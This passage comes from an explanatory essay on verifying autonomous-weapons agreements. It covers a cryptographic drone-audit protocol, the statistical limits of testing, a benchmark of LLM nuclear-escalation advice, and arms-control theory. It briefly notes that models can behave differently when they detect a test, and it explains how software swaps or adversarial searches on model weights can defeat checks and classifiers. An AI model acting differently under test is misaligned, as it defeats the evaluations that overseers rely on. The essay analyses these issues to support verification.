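4. **Strike.** At 14:03:00 the program marks what it classifies as a radar and sends the image to the console. An officer approves the attack at 14:03:41. The console's box creates an identifier and sends it to the drone, whose box logs its arrival at 14:03:42 and the missile release at 14:03:45.
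5. **Return.** The owner downloads the log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain.
6. **Complaint.** The neighbouring country says that the drone attacked a clinic without human approval, and the treaty organisation asks the owner for the record.
7. **Audit.** The organisation compares the hashes, the times, the software total and the number of missiles used. The owner can then show the image in a closed room. It can also give a zero-knowledge proof that the declared program marked that target in that image.

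In this version the drone receives the identifier before it fires, so inspectors can establish the order of approval and release from the drone's own log. In the 2013 proposal, the console sent the identifier immediately after the attack, so inspectors had to compare the clocks in two boxes. A clock that gains one millionth of its running time drifts by about 0.09 seconds a day, or nearly eight seconds between inspections 90 days apart. That is longer than the four seconds between approval and release in the example.

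| Audit result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Everything matches | Someone using the officer's key approved the attack before release, and the drone was running the declared software |
| The log shows a release but no identifier | The drone fired without approval, or a glass box failed |
| The record does not match its identifier | Someone altered the record after the strike |
| The software total differs from the declaration | Someone changed the program after the inspection |
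| The owner says the record is lost | Either a real loss or a cover-up |

If the neighbour shot the drone down, the console's record would survive. The neighbour would have the wreck, including the glass box, but could not forge entries without the box's signing key.

Under this protocol, a drone could not fire without an identifier, so it would be useless when an enemy jammed its link. Armed forces want autonomous drones largely for places where they expect jamming, so they would resist the rule especially for the weapons that most worry rivals. An audit also takes days at best, and the protocol covers only the drones that the owner declares.

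Gubrud and Altmann argued in a short later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, that evidence after the fact, together with routine inspections and ordinary intelligence, would deter cheating because its military benefits are uncertain. This is plausible for a state that expects to face other governments after a border skirmish, but less so for a state about to begin a major war, which would have little to fear from a later audit or from the exposure of a false launch notice. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann accepted that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures.

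### Testing how a program will behave

Even if every identification succeeded, the inspectors would know which program the drone was running but not what it would do next. They could not learn that by reading the trained program's weights, so they would have to test the program.

Statistics limits what testing can show. If a program fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the 3/n rule that the previous section used for drone encounters. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is therefore 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise it to about 0.16%.

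A 0.1% limit on the failure rate is weak assurance for a weapon. If the true rate were that high and a country's drones made 1,000 attack decisions in a war, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the inspector would need three million clean trials, which would take almost six years at one a minute, day and night. Simulated trials are faster, but they show only how the program behaves in the simulator, and it may behave differently in war.

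The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the situations in a war are unlike anything in the tests, and the program fails in half of them. Its overall failure rate would be at least 0.5%, five times the limit that 3,000 clean trials seemed to establish. An opponent would create such situations on purpose. Models can also act differently when they detect a test.

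*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much the answers of AI models depend on the scenario. It contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation in a crisis. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five actions to a government, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure, such as one saying that the state's survival was at stake. They gave the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight large language models five times each, which produced about 380,000 answers.

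On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear action in others. Part of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that makes models choose words partly at random and shuffled the order of the options each time. A weapon's designer could switch off the random word choice, and an inspector who repeated an input would then normally see the same output. A small change in the input might still alter the answer.

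Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than adding pressure. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The sentences that added pressure raised the share by at most 8 percentage points for any model. An inspector who tested these models only as advisers to the United States would have underestimated the North Korean figure by two thirds.

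A model's answers to one kind of question did not reliably predict its answers to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

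Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may reflect real strategy, since some governments openly threaten early nuclear use. They had no human answers for comparison, and a model choosing from a list is very different from a commander using software in a crisis. When they repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it 19% of the time. The results apply only to the model versions tested. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what AI would do in a war, but stronger evidence that a few hundred well-chosen questions cannot describe a model's behaviour in general.

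### How software differs from a warhead

Inspectors cannot measure a program as they measure a plutonium warhead, and the program's owner can replace it over a radio link in seconds without breaking a seal. A software check therefore shows only what was running at the time of the check. In the protocol above, the glass box would log the change, but the owner would hold that box nearly all the time.

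A program can also lose its military value when others see it, because they can learn how to defeat it. A rival who has the weights of a drone's recognition program can run it millions of times to search for a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a lorry. The information barriers that inspectors designed for nuclear warheads protect a different kind of secret, one that would help a rival build a warhead but not stop one in flight.

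### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of problem explains why countries so seldom agree to limit weapons. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that neither side is cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use the information to win a war. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides arm instead, even though both would be better off with a deal.

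In a simplified form of their model, one government, B, might secretly build a weapon and another, A, watches for it. B keeps the deal if

chance of being caught × joint gain from the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

Suppose that in each period B's secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding, after which A will see the weapon. Success is worth 60 to B, so the expected gain is 6. The effort costs 1, and the deal is worth 10 to the two sides combined. If A's spies and satellites detect 20% of the efforts that have not yet succeeded, the chance of being caught is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. The left side is then 0.28 × 10, or 2.8, and the right side is 6 − 1, or 5, so B cheats. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 50%, the left side becomes 5.5 and B complies. But if the inspectors also learned enough for A to gain more than 10 by attacking, A would attack no matter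 what share of the deal it received.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the inspections never convinced other countries that its weapons programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspections only when they thought the risk was small.

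Under this trade-off, a full inspection of a drone's software would reveal too much, but cryptography offers a partial solution. Hashes and signed software totals reveal almost nothing about the program, and a zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights. Iraq's fear does not apply to a hash, because a hash contains no map of a base.

Testing how the software behaves is different, because even a sealed test that reports only "pass" or "fail" can reveal too much. Inspectors who learn that a program fails to recognise a tank under a certain net know how to hide tanks from it. The two sides could agree to test only how well the drone avoids schools, hospitals and civilian aircraft, but a failure there would suggest how to disguise a command post.

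Others think the trade-off is not the main obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that how to share evidence safely matters only once two governments are open to a deal. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further, arguing in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements with Russia and China are impossible because both want to overturn the existing order. War on the Rocks, by contrast, looked beyond the American–Russian record and found that countries have also reached agreements when relations were tense.

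Better techniques can make a deal easier to accept for governments that already want one, but they cannot create the will to negotiate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that research done now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises. It also predicts severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Governments that wanted an agreement would probably begin with hashes and sealed records, which reveal the least information.
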